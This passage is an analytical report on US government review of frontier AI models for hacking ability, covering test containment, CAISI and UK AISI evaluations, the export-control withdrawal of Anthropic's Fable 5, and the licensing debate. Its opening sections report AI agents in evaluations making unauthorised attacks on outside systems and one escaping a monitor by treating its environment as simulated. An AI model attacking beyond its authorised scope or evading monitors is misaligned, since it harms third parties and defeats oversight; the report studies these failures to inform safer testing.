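The testers have since tightened their controls. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that by October 1 AISI had restricted internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and could resume most of its work. OpenAI isolated risky workloads more strictly and now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all tool-using evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It expects staff to pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic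 added monitors that block actions as they happen and set requirements for outside testers who use models without safeguards.

These changes address the known failures, but the models are also changing. AISI reported in September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Monitoring can also fail. When Anthropic tried a new monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor raised no alarm because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

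### Containment in a government test

A government that tests whether models can penetrate networks has to recreate most of the conditions behind these incidents: a capable model with its safeguards off, a difficult target and enough time for the model to keep trying. Testers learn little about how the model would perform against real networks if the target is too artificial, but the model may find any outside connection the test network has.

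The NSA has long run isolated networks, which should make a simple configuration error less likely. Isolation is harder if a developer provides only an interface to its model, because the test network then needs a connection to the developer's computers. Even an isolated agent can learn things its operators want to keep private. In an AISI experiment, an agent inside a test environment identified the institute by name, inferred one operator's identity and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. In a classified facility, the agent's output and logs could therefore contain secrets, which would make them harder to share with the developer.

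Stopping an agent that is attacking the wrong target requires live monitoring of the agent and someone with the authority to end the run. The access logs reported in August do not solve this containment problem, because they record who used a model and cannot stop an attack. An accidental attack could also have diplomatic consequences, because a foreign company that traced the intrusion to the NSA might reasonably take it for espionage.

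An accident would also use up the review window. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but took roughly nine weeks to resume most of its testing. After a pause of that length, officials would have to rely on partial results or ask the developer to postpone the release.

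## How this compares with evaluations already under way

The US government was testing unreleased AI models well before the framework, through voluntary agreements between developers and a small civilian office. The British government has tested frontier models since November 2023, and developers run their own cyber tests. A large American developer that joins the framework therefore adds a fourth kind of testing to the three it already knows.

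### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration created within NIST. In August 2024 the institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Both companies agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service noted that the agreements left out other frontier companies and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025, and CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities.

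On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with three more companies: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which is now SpaceX's AI business. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes how this access works. CAISI can test models before and after public release, and developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from other agencies can take part in the tests, which can also be run in classified environments. The TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across government, gives regular feedback. Most of what the framework's review involves was therefore already possible a month before Trump signed the order.

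By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models. One model can go through several evaluations, so the number of models is probably lower. NIST did not say how many of the evaluations tested hacking ability.

Some of this work involves finding flaws in AI products themselves, rather than measuring how well a model can attack other software. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI said its work with NIST had led to insights into two new vulnerabilities. A developer benefits directly from letting government testers in, because it can fix such flaws before attackers find them.

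The May announcement disappeared from the agency's website within days. In *‘It feels like early COVID’*, a CNN report from August, Gold wrote that the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with the planned executive order. There is no sign that the agreements ended. CAISI's current page on the NIST website, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists voluntary agreements with developers among the unit's tasks. The title is the unit's new name, which includes "Super Intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI.

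### A published CAISI evaluation

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is an example of a CAISI evaluation with published methods. It covers GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that the UK AI Security Institute also tested in the summer. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers, so the developer could not see the tests. It accessed the American comparison models through cloud services, with the outer filters switched off. Those models kept the refusals their developers had trained into them, so their scores may still understate what they can do.

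CAISI used two cyber benchmarks for the comparison. ExploitBench covers 41 recent flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI checks for 16 signs of progress, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses, and reports the share the model achieved. CTF-Archive, the other benchmark, is a set of difficult capture-the-flag puzzles.

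| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are nearly equal at writing exploits, but GPT-5.5 scores 22 points higher on the puzzles. If the government based its threshold mostly on puzzles, GPT-5.5 could meet it and Opus 4.8 could fall short, despite their similar ability to write exploits.

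CAISI combines results like these into a single scale with a statistical method from educational testing, item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

The method estimates both sets of numbers from the table of which models solved which tasks. CAISI then rescales them so that a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. For example, if one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, or odds of 1 to 1, a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance. On a harder task that the first model solves 10% of the time, the second would succeed about 53% of the time. On this scale, GLM-5.2 scored close to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

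The formula assumes that the same tasks are hard for every model, which the results for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 contradict. It is therefore better suited to following a trend across many models than to deciding a close case, which it does poorly. A model's score on a single benchmark can also vary. In their later joint report on Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI reported a different ExploitBench score for GLM-5.2, 24%, perhaps because the settings differed. A change of two or three points would not affect the ranking here, but it could move a model across a fixed threshold.

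CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-writing tasks presented without the malicious framing.

The timing of two assessments gives a rough idea of what officials can do in 30 days. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, and CAISI finished its assessment 22 days later, on July 8, and published it on July 17 (CAISI, 2026). It covered software, science, mathematics and safeguards as well as hacking. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared a week after the model's release, though it was preliminary and used only a few tests. A month therefore seems long enough for a competent team to run standard benchmarks, but neither case shows whether experts could explore an unfamiliar model in depth in that time.

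### The instruction to stop publishing

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. According to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

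On June 30, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science office about the reports. His letter, included in the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), asks the administration to let CAISI publish where possible and work alongside the NSA. Gold's sources later described a broader restriction that barred CAISI from communicating with the public or attending interagency meetings.

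Some later publications don't fit a complete halt. The GLM-5.2 assessment came out 17 days after Budd's letter, and the joint report on Kimi K3 six days after that. NIST's website also lists a later item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, and draft guidance on testing. Yet *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported on November 8 that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

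All the model assessments on NIST's list from after June are of Chinese models. Most likely, the restriction continued for American models, or officials approved the Chinese assessments as exceptions. The GLM-5.2 report still includes scores for several American models because CAISI needed them for comparison. The public or selected partners already had access to those models, so publishing their scores did not reveal the results of a confidential review.

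The halt also took away less than it might seem, because CAISI had published few assessments of American models before June, although it had completed more than 40 evaluations. One exception was a joint pre-release test with its British counterpart in late 2024. The agreements with developers never included a promise to publish results, and the instruction made CAISI less likely to start publishing them regularly.

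### Civilian or security agencies

The dispute over who should lead the testing began before the order. On May 4, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that ONCD was discussing a plan to make the Pentagon responsible for safety testing of models used by federal, state and local governments. The Washington Post's *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, described a sharp split over giving intelligence agencies a larger role. One person told the reporters that the contest between Commerce officials and national security aides was a "knife fight". The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* described a third group in the dispute, officials close to industry, and blamed the fight for stalling federal policy.

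The order settled part of this by letting the NSA director decide which models are covered. Some officials objected that the order assigned CAISI's existing work to a new group, according to the Journal's sources.

The NSA and CAISI each have practical arguments in their favor. The NSA knows how states attack networks and can test models on secret targets. Budd praised the NSA's expertise while defending CAISI. CAISI's supporters told CNN that it is the only agency with the right staff, and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work. CAISI also has working relationships with the AI companies. Much of the industry wants it as the main point of contact, and in early June OpenAI called for strengthening it.

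CAISI's weakness is its small size. Gold put its staff at about 30 and its annual funding below $15 million. The Associated Press reported $10 million, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. CAISI has also lost two directors in 2026. The first lasted only days in April, and the second resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since.

In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics worry that officials could soften or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think a closer connection to the president could bring the unit more money and attention, but neither group can point to results yet.

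Responsibility for testing may be splitting along classified and unclassified lines. NIST currently describes CAISI as leading "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks, while the order assigns the classified benchmark to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. In August, however, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* reported that the White House was still working out what NIST and CISA would do.

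### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AISI tests many of the same American models, but the British government has no say over their release in the United States, and AISI depends on the developers' cooperation for access. It has a research partnership with Google DeepMind, and Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere have signed memoranda of understanding with the British government that commit them to working with AISI. It sometimes gets models before launch, as it did with the version of Mythos 5.2 in its December report on monitoring.

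It publishes much more than CAISI does. Its results for Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and the Astra models are the main public evidence of what American models can do on a cyber range, and it kept publishing through the summer when CAISI was under instructions to stop. It also discloses failures, including its own July incident.

UK AISI does hold some results back. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public account of trends across models, drew on two years of testing. AISI used internal evaluations to make its first estimate of how far open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking, and it described those evaluations publicly only when it had a newer figure. The newer gap was widest on cyber ranges, at about seven months, where AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed like a Claude model from November 2025.

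The British work is useful to the NSA because the two countries' testers can share methods, as the Kimi K3 assessment shows. But AISI's published scores do not use the American threshold, so a developer can't tell from them whether its model is covered.

### Developers' own tests

Developers have the earliest and fullest access to their models. They can test unfinished versions, retrain them and repeat the test, which outside evaluators rarely have time to do. They also hire specialist companies such as Irregular to help with testing. They usually publish a summary of the results in a system card, a document released with the model. The card may also mention testing by governments, but the developer decides which of those findings to include.

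A company's own tests can affect a release more directly than any government review. OpenAI, for example, delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's release after rating the model Critical. Last Week in AI (2026) reports that OpenAI had warned of that possibility on August 18, two weeks before it announced the rating. No published account attributes the delay to the framework. The drawback of these tests is that the company sets the threshold, chooses the tests and loses money if it delays a release.

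It can be hard to tell which arrangement a company used to give the government early access. Google said on July 21 that it had made its 3.5 Flash Cyber model available to the government before release, according to Forlini. Agencies had not yet finished the framework, so this was not a review under its final terms. The access could have come under Google DeepMind's existing agreement with CAISI, or through ONCD, which had started clearing partners for other companies' models in June. Google's statement does not show what officials tested or found.

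The same caution applies to models released since August. AISI has published tests of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. NIST's list includes no American tests of these models. The NSA may have tested all three, but the British results are not evidence that it did.

### The four arrangements compared

| | Framework | CAISI agreements | UK AISI | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
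| Legal basis | Section 3(b) of the order; voluntary | Voluntary agreements with companies | Voluntary partnerships and memoranda | Company policy |
| Who tests | Treasury, NSA and CISA share the benchmark; other agencies may help | CAISI, with staff from other agencies | The institute's own staff, sometimes with CAISI | Company staff and hired specialists |
| Subjects | Cyber capability | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; foreign models | Cyber, safeguards, models' conduct and other security risks | Set by each company, usually including cyber |
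| Timing | Up to 30 days before partner release | Before and after release | Before and after release | From development onwards |
| Who sees results | Officials; developers "as appropriate" | Officials and developers; the public mainly for Chinese models | Officials and developers; the public for many tests | The company; the public in summary |
| Effect on release | No power to block under section 3 | No power to block; companies can make voluntary fixes | No power to block | The company can delay, restrict or cancel |

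The table describes formal powers. In practice officials can influence a release without a legal power to stop it, as they did with GPT-5.6.

### What the framework repeats and what it adds

The framework largely repeats the central feature of the CAISI agreements, voluntary government access to unreleased models. According to press reports, it was expected to cover three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three had such agreements by May. CAISI could already test their models with safeguards reduced, invite experts from other agencies and work in classified settings.

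The framework also leaves some existing practices alone. Campus Technology, citing Politico, reports that the three companies asked in joint comments on the draft that developers remain free to run A/B tests without government interference, and that the White House agreed. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to different groups and compares the results. If those groups include ordinary users, they may use a version of a model that officials have not yet seen.

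The framework's additions are mostly administrative, but they could matter. It creates an official category of covered models and has the NSA director decide which models belong to it. NIST's account of the CAISI agreements describes testing and feedback but no comparable designation. The framework also sets a maximum period for access, so developers have a date to plan around.

The classified benchmark may be the main technical addition, because it can use secret targets and knowledge of real attacks that CAISI's public tests must leave out. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told CNN that only a government can properly test whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. But he considered CAISI essential to this work, so his example supports government testing more than it supports NSA leadership.

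The biggest practical change is that developers and officials choose trusted partners together. CAISI can tell a developer that a model finds flaws in hospital software, but its agreements, as NIST describes them, do not give the hospital early access to the model, whereas the framework provides a way to do so. A developer can arrange early access itself, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but officials may know of important operators that are not among its customers.

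The framework might also reach new companies. Meta was not among the five companies with CAISI agreements in May, but it attended the August briefing. Its models may be too weak to count as covered, however, so the framework may not apply to them.

In other respects the framework is narrower than existing evaluations. It does not test whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and its review window closes before release, while CAISI and AISI can test a model again later. The government gains a specialised cyber test if the framework supplements their work, but loses coverage of other dangers if it replaces CAISI's testing.

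Duplicated testing is a smaller risk. The NSA, CAISI and AISI could all test the same model in the same month, each needing accounts, computing power and help from the engineers who are trying to finish it. CAISI could run the unclassified tests once and pass the results to the NSA, which would then add only the classified ones. That would require the two agencies to talk, and CNN reported that interagency meetings were off limits to CAISI, which suggests that they did not always do so in the summer.

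### Outside auditors

A different kind of check is due at the end of 2026. On September 29, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments made with Trump. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing", and by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News. On December 3 Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027.

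Internal controls are the rules and routines a company uses to prevent mistakes. For an AI company, they could include a second person's approval for any test with safeguards off, or the authority for someone to stop an agent that leaves its test network. The published terms do not list what auditors will examine, but the phrase suggests they will examine the company's conduct rather than the abilities of any one model.

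A 30-day cyber review would not have applied to the internal research model behind most of the activity in OpenAI's July breach of Hugging Face, and it would probably have missed the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. An auditor, by contrast, could check whether monitoring covered every risky test, how quickly staff responded to warnings and, a year later, whether the company had fixed the problem.

Auditors would be a poor substitute for the cyber tests. They can confirm that a company followed its testing procedure, but they would have to repeat the tests to establish how good the model is at writing exploits. They also have a conflict of interest if the companies they examine choose and pay them.

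The companies involved differ too. Nvidia signed up for audits although its open models are exempt from the framework, and Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but is not among the six companies Reuters named. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because auditors hired by December 31 could spend their first month relying on the companies' own policies while they wait for the government's minimum standards.

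## Whether developers can decline

Formally, a developer can decline. Section 3(b) lists what developers "would be able to" do but requires none of it. The Federal Register text sets no penalty for not participating or for leaving a review before it ends.

Under section 3(c), officials also cannot cite section 3 as authority to require approval for a model. The NSA, for example, could not use it to require a company to get approval before releasing a covered model. The limit applies to the development, publication, release and distribution of new models. But it is much narrower than a ban on licensing, because it does not affect agencies' powers under other laws and the president can amend the order by signing another. Developers also could not sue to enforce it.

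The lack of a statute may protect developers more than section 3(c) does. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing through this order, because the order relies on no existing statute and Congress has not passed a new one, and that courts would have immediately stopped any attempt. If that is right, section 3(c) disclaims a power the president did not have. Developers lose this protection, however, if an older law lets officials stop a release, and the Commerce Department used such a law ten days after Trump signed the order.

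It is unclear whether any company has formally joined the framework. Fortune reported that the companies at the August briefing agreed to the arrangement, while Campus Technology wrote that no agreements were announced. Both reports could be right if companies expressed support at the meeting but nobody published a commitment. A company that supports the framework could presumably still keep a particular model out of it.

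### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after the signing. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026) and had safeguards meant to block most hacking requests. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations helped the company attack those safeguards for a total of thousands of hours in the weeks before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of a model's blocked abilities.

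Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, required the company to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or providing it to a foreign person anywhere (News Times, 2026, reprinting a Bloomberg report). The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

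Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply. It could hardly have checked the nationality of hundreds of millions of users in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic said the letter did not explain the national security concern in detail. An unnamed official gave Axios a fuller explanation, which Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes. The official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay "locked down" until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. According to Transformer, a jailbreak report, apparently from Amazon, had prompted the decision.

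Anthropic also believed that a jailbreak had caused the alarm, but it disputed the danger. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt all new frontier releases.

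Security specialists raised a related objection, that defenders also ask models to find and fix flaws in code. Alex Stamos, the security executive who doubted the need for GOLD EAGLE, told Axios that officials had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research" (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

The two explanations conflict less than they seem to. If officials mainly wanted time to secure government networks, the model's overall hacking ability would have worried them more than the few flaws in one demonstration. Anthropic could then be right that the jailbreak was minor and still not have addressed the government's main concern. But a ban on foreign users was an indirect way to gain that time. Transformer concluded that officials wanted to stop everyone from using Fable 5 and chose export controls because Anthropic could comply only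 by shutting the model down.

The restrictions ended in stages. On June 26, the Commerce Department let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a small approved group. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers could use Fable 5 again from July 1 on platforms that Anthropic controls. Fable 5 had been offline for 19 days.

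Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). He did not identify a test that Fable had failed in June and later passed. Another developer reading his explanation would not know what to change to avoid the same treatment.

### How an export rule stopped a domestic release

Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technical knowledge to other countries and their citizens. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security normally publishes a list of controlled items. An exporter looks up its product and the destination to find out whether it needs a licence. The rules can also apply inside the United States. If an engineer shows controlled chip designs to a foreign colleague in the same office, the law may treat this as a "deemed export" to the colleague's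 country.

US administrations have used these controls to limit China's access to advanced chips. The June directive, by contrast, applied to one company's commercial AI service, covered friendly countries as well as rivals, and took effect after customers had started using the product. According to PYMNTS, Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation and advised AI companies to consider whether they needed ways to check their users' nationality.

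The directive's legal basis is open to doubt. When a customer in Paris asks Fable 5 a question, the model's weights stay on the provider's servers and the customer receives only the answer. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review examined whether this counts as a "release" of controlled technology under the export rules. The directive restricted the models themselves. The department could have argued that each answer is a release, because the user receives it, but the directive did not mention individual answers or specify which of them would contain controlled information. If the department meant to control answers that a model might give in the future, that would conflict with the bureau's own position that potential access is not a release.

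The essay also considered whether the department could have added the models to its list of controlled items, which in principle would have avoided the argument about deemed exports. The June episode did not settle these questions, because Anthropic complied and negotiated. A company whose best product is offline gains more from a quick settlement than from a court victory months later. Officials can therefore stop a release for a few weeks with a legal theory that might not hold up in court.

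### The argument that review amounts to licensing

Under a licensing system, a company needs permission to sell a product. Critics argue that the government can produce the same result without a licensing law if companies expect it to punish them for releasing a model without approval.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", repeating a prediction made when Trump signed it. It added that nobody knew the requirements for a licence. Even the administration did not seem to know which safety practices would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. In June, AI developers had no equivalent of a building code to consult before seeking approval.

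Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues at more length that the government's steps add up to a licensing system, although it accepts that no single step created one. Its reasons are that the government now sets the standard for covered models, helps decide who gets them early and influences when the public can use them. It also argues that the June directive implicitly threatens every later developer. Its main example is OpenAI, which had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 but limited the model at the government's request two weeks after the directive.

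The think tank's main worry is favouritism. It says officials could, for example, clear the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but refuse the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. It cites no evidence that either has happened. It still suggests that Congress may need to give the government temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure requirements and court review.

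The critics differ politically. The Center for American Progress is close to the Democratic Party, while the Foundation for American Innovation is on the right. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also argues that the review is licensing in practice, as does *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026). Party loyalty is therefore unlikely to explain the criticism. But the critics rely heavily on the same two episodes, the Anthropic directive and the GPT-5.6 preview, so their agreement adds little new evidence.

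OpenAI received a request over GPT-5.6, while Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties. No one has reported such an order against another American developer. Lee (2026) argued in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the treatment of GPT-5.6 answered the question of whether officials had singled out Anthropic. It does show that they were willing to intervene in another company's release, but not that they would impose a similar order on one.

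Anthropic was also an unusual target. It had been fighting the Pentagon since early 2026 over limits on military use of its models, and the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. An appeals court upheld a parallel designation in September. Transformer found it hard to tell whether the June directive was motivated by concern about safety or hostility to the company. If hostility played a large part, the directive is weaker evidence of how officials would treat another developer. The California ruling still supports the fear that the government may retaliate against a company that refuses it.

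In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. VandeHei wrote that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. If officials have rejected models and developers have obeyed, that is close to licensing in practice. But VandeHei does not name the models, give dates or identify the legal authority. Some of the "several" could be Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, which were already public knowledge. The claim deserves weight because he had just spent a week talking to people in Washington and San Francisco, but it does not show how often officials stop a release.

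### Why companies might cooperate anyway

Defenders of the framework can cite section 3(c), which explicitly disclaims licensing, against the claim that the order itself created a licensing system. But critics are mostly talking about powers outside the order. A better defence is that companies had been cooperating long before anyone threatened them, starting with the 2024 testing agreements that NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

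This history makes it plausible that a developer would join the framework willingly, but it explains less well why a company would delay a launch. CAISI's agreements gave testers access but no say over the release date, so a company could cooperate fully and still launch when it liked.

Large developers have their own reasons to support government review, so they might take part even if they faced no threat. Just Security argues that review lends them the authority of the state and lets them help write the rules, while smaller competitors struggle to catch up. An OpenAI executive told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations because no laboratory should make such decisions alone. The law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the agencies early to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners.

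But a company can want government testing without wanting the government to decide when its models launch. RANE (2026) reported that OpenAI, discussing GPT-5.6, said this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default". In its June statement, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that Congress creates it and the process is transparent and based on technical facts. Both companies support oversight in principle, but that does not mean they consented to how officials acted in June.

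Supporters can also argue that early review makes harsher action less likely. If testers find a serious jailbreak while only they and the developer have the model, the developer can fix it without taking anything away from customers. The Fable 5 withdrawal shows how disruptive late intervention can be, but it also shows the argument's weakness. The government had tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch and still forced Anthropic to withdraw the model three days after launch. Early review protects a developer only if officials raise their objections during the review, and the order does not require them to.

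A threat can influence a company even if officials are unlikely to carry it out. Suppose joining the framework delays a launch by seven days, while a withdrawal lasts 19 days, as Fable 5's did. Suppose also that a day offline costs three times as much as a day of launch delay, because customers already depend on the model. A withdrawal then costs as much as 57 days of delay. If the company cares only about these costs, joining is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of withdrawal by more than 7/57, or about 12 percentage points.

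If joining takes the full 30 days, it is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of withdrawal by about 53 percentage points. A large company that can run government tests alongside its own might join in response to a modest threat, while a company that has to delay release by the whole month might reasonably decline and risk withdrawal. The figures are invented, but the example shows why a developer might call its participation voluntary, because it made the choice itself, and critics might call it coerced, because the government made declining riskier.

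### The NSA's request on cryptography

A later dispute gives some evidence of how developers respond when the NSA makes a request without any published legal order. It concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank payments, passwords and private messages secret. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI since the summer that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results.

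Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, said all three companies had paused. Its two unnamed sources said Google paused in November, and one said Anthropic had been on hold since October. VandeHei, however, wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied.

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards so that their models would not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

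The statement does not directly address the reported pause, so it does not contradict the reports. It defends the research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both accounts may be accurate, because a company could stop searching for new attacks and still test each model's cryptographic ability before release. Reuters' account of the pause is more specific than VandeHei's. OpenAI declined to comment to Reuters beyond the statement.

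If the companies did pause, they lost valuable time. One of Reuters' sources said the halt had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The halt frustrated AI researchers and cryptographers. Yet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly endorsed the government's role. He called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said officials were right to make the decisions about it. He may believe this, but a company that depends on official goodwill also has reason to say it.

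The NSA was considering rules that would go further, requiring people in the AI industry to hold government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and giving the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Many of the companies' researchers are foreign citizens, so a clearance rule could exclude them from their own field. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expected the effort to fail because foreign AI companies could do the same research. The US government tried and failed to control the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s.

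Officials also cited the companies' voluntary promises in this dispute. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who said it was "critical" that frontier developers act responsibly, as they had committed to do in September's voluntary White House Accord. Clayton did not threaten them, but a company that now refused a request would have to explain why it was not breaking its word.

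The NSA's cryptography request falls outside the framework. It concerns research rather than release, and section 3 gives the NSA no role in directing what companies study. But the NSA director also decides which models are covered, so a developer that refused the request might worry about how officials would treat its next model. There is no public evidence that the NSA has linked the request to its treatment of developers' models.

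### What a refusal would reveal

No company is publicly known to have kept a covered model out of the review, released it on schedule and suffered no consequences, so the right to refuse has not been visibly tested. Such a case would be the best evidence that developers can decline. Its absence does not prove compulsion, because developers might all have found the review worthwhile.

Some launches, such as those by Meta and SpaceXAI in July, do not show whether developers can decline. Nobody reported that officials had limited the models these companies released, but the framework was not finished then. It also might not apply to either company, in which case neither had anything to decline.

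The closest thing to a refusal came when officials wanted Anthropic to pause the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By the official's account, the company did not agree, and it lost both models within three days of launch. This is strong evidence that refusing a request to delay can have serious consequences, but weaker evidence about refusing a review, because Anthropic had let the government test its safeguards and the agencies had not yet written the framework.

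Future cases could be more informative.

| Situation | Result that would suggest cooperation | Result that would suggest compulsion |
|---|---|---|
| A developer keeps a covered model out of the review | It releases the model and keeps its government contracts | Officials restrict the model or punish the company without new evidence of danger |
| A developer offers ten days of access instead of 30 | Officials test what they can in that time | Officials insist on the full period and the company gives way |
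| Officials object to the release date | The company can keep its date after hearing their reasons | The company waits because it expects an export-control order |
| Testers find the same flaw in a reviewed model and an unreviewed one | Officials treat both models alike | Officials withdraw only the unreviewed model |

A single case could still mislead, because officials who withdrew a model after its company skipped the review might be punishing the refusal or responding to a real danger that a review would have caught earlier. The last comparison in the table is the most useful because it holds the danger roughly constant. Outsiders would need to know which models officials had reviewed and what technical reason they gave for each restriction to make that comparison. Lutnick's public explanation in June would not have been enough for that.

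## Secrecy and outside checks

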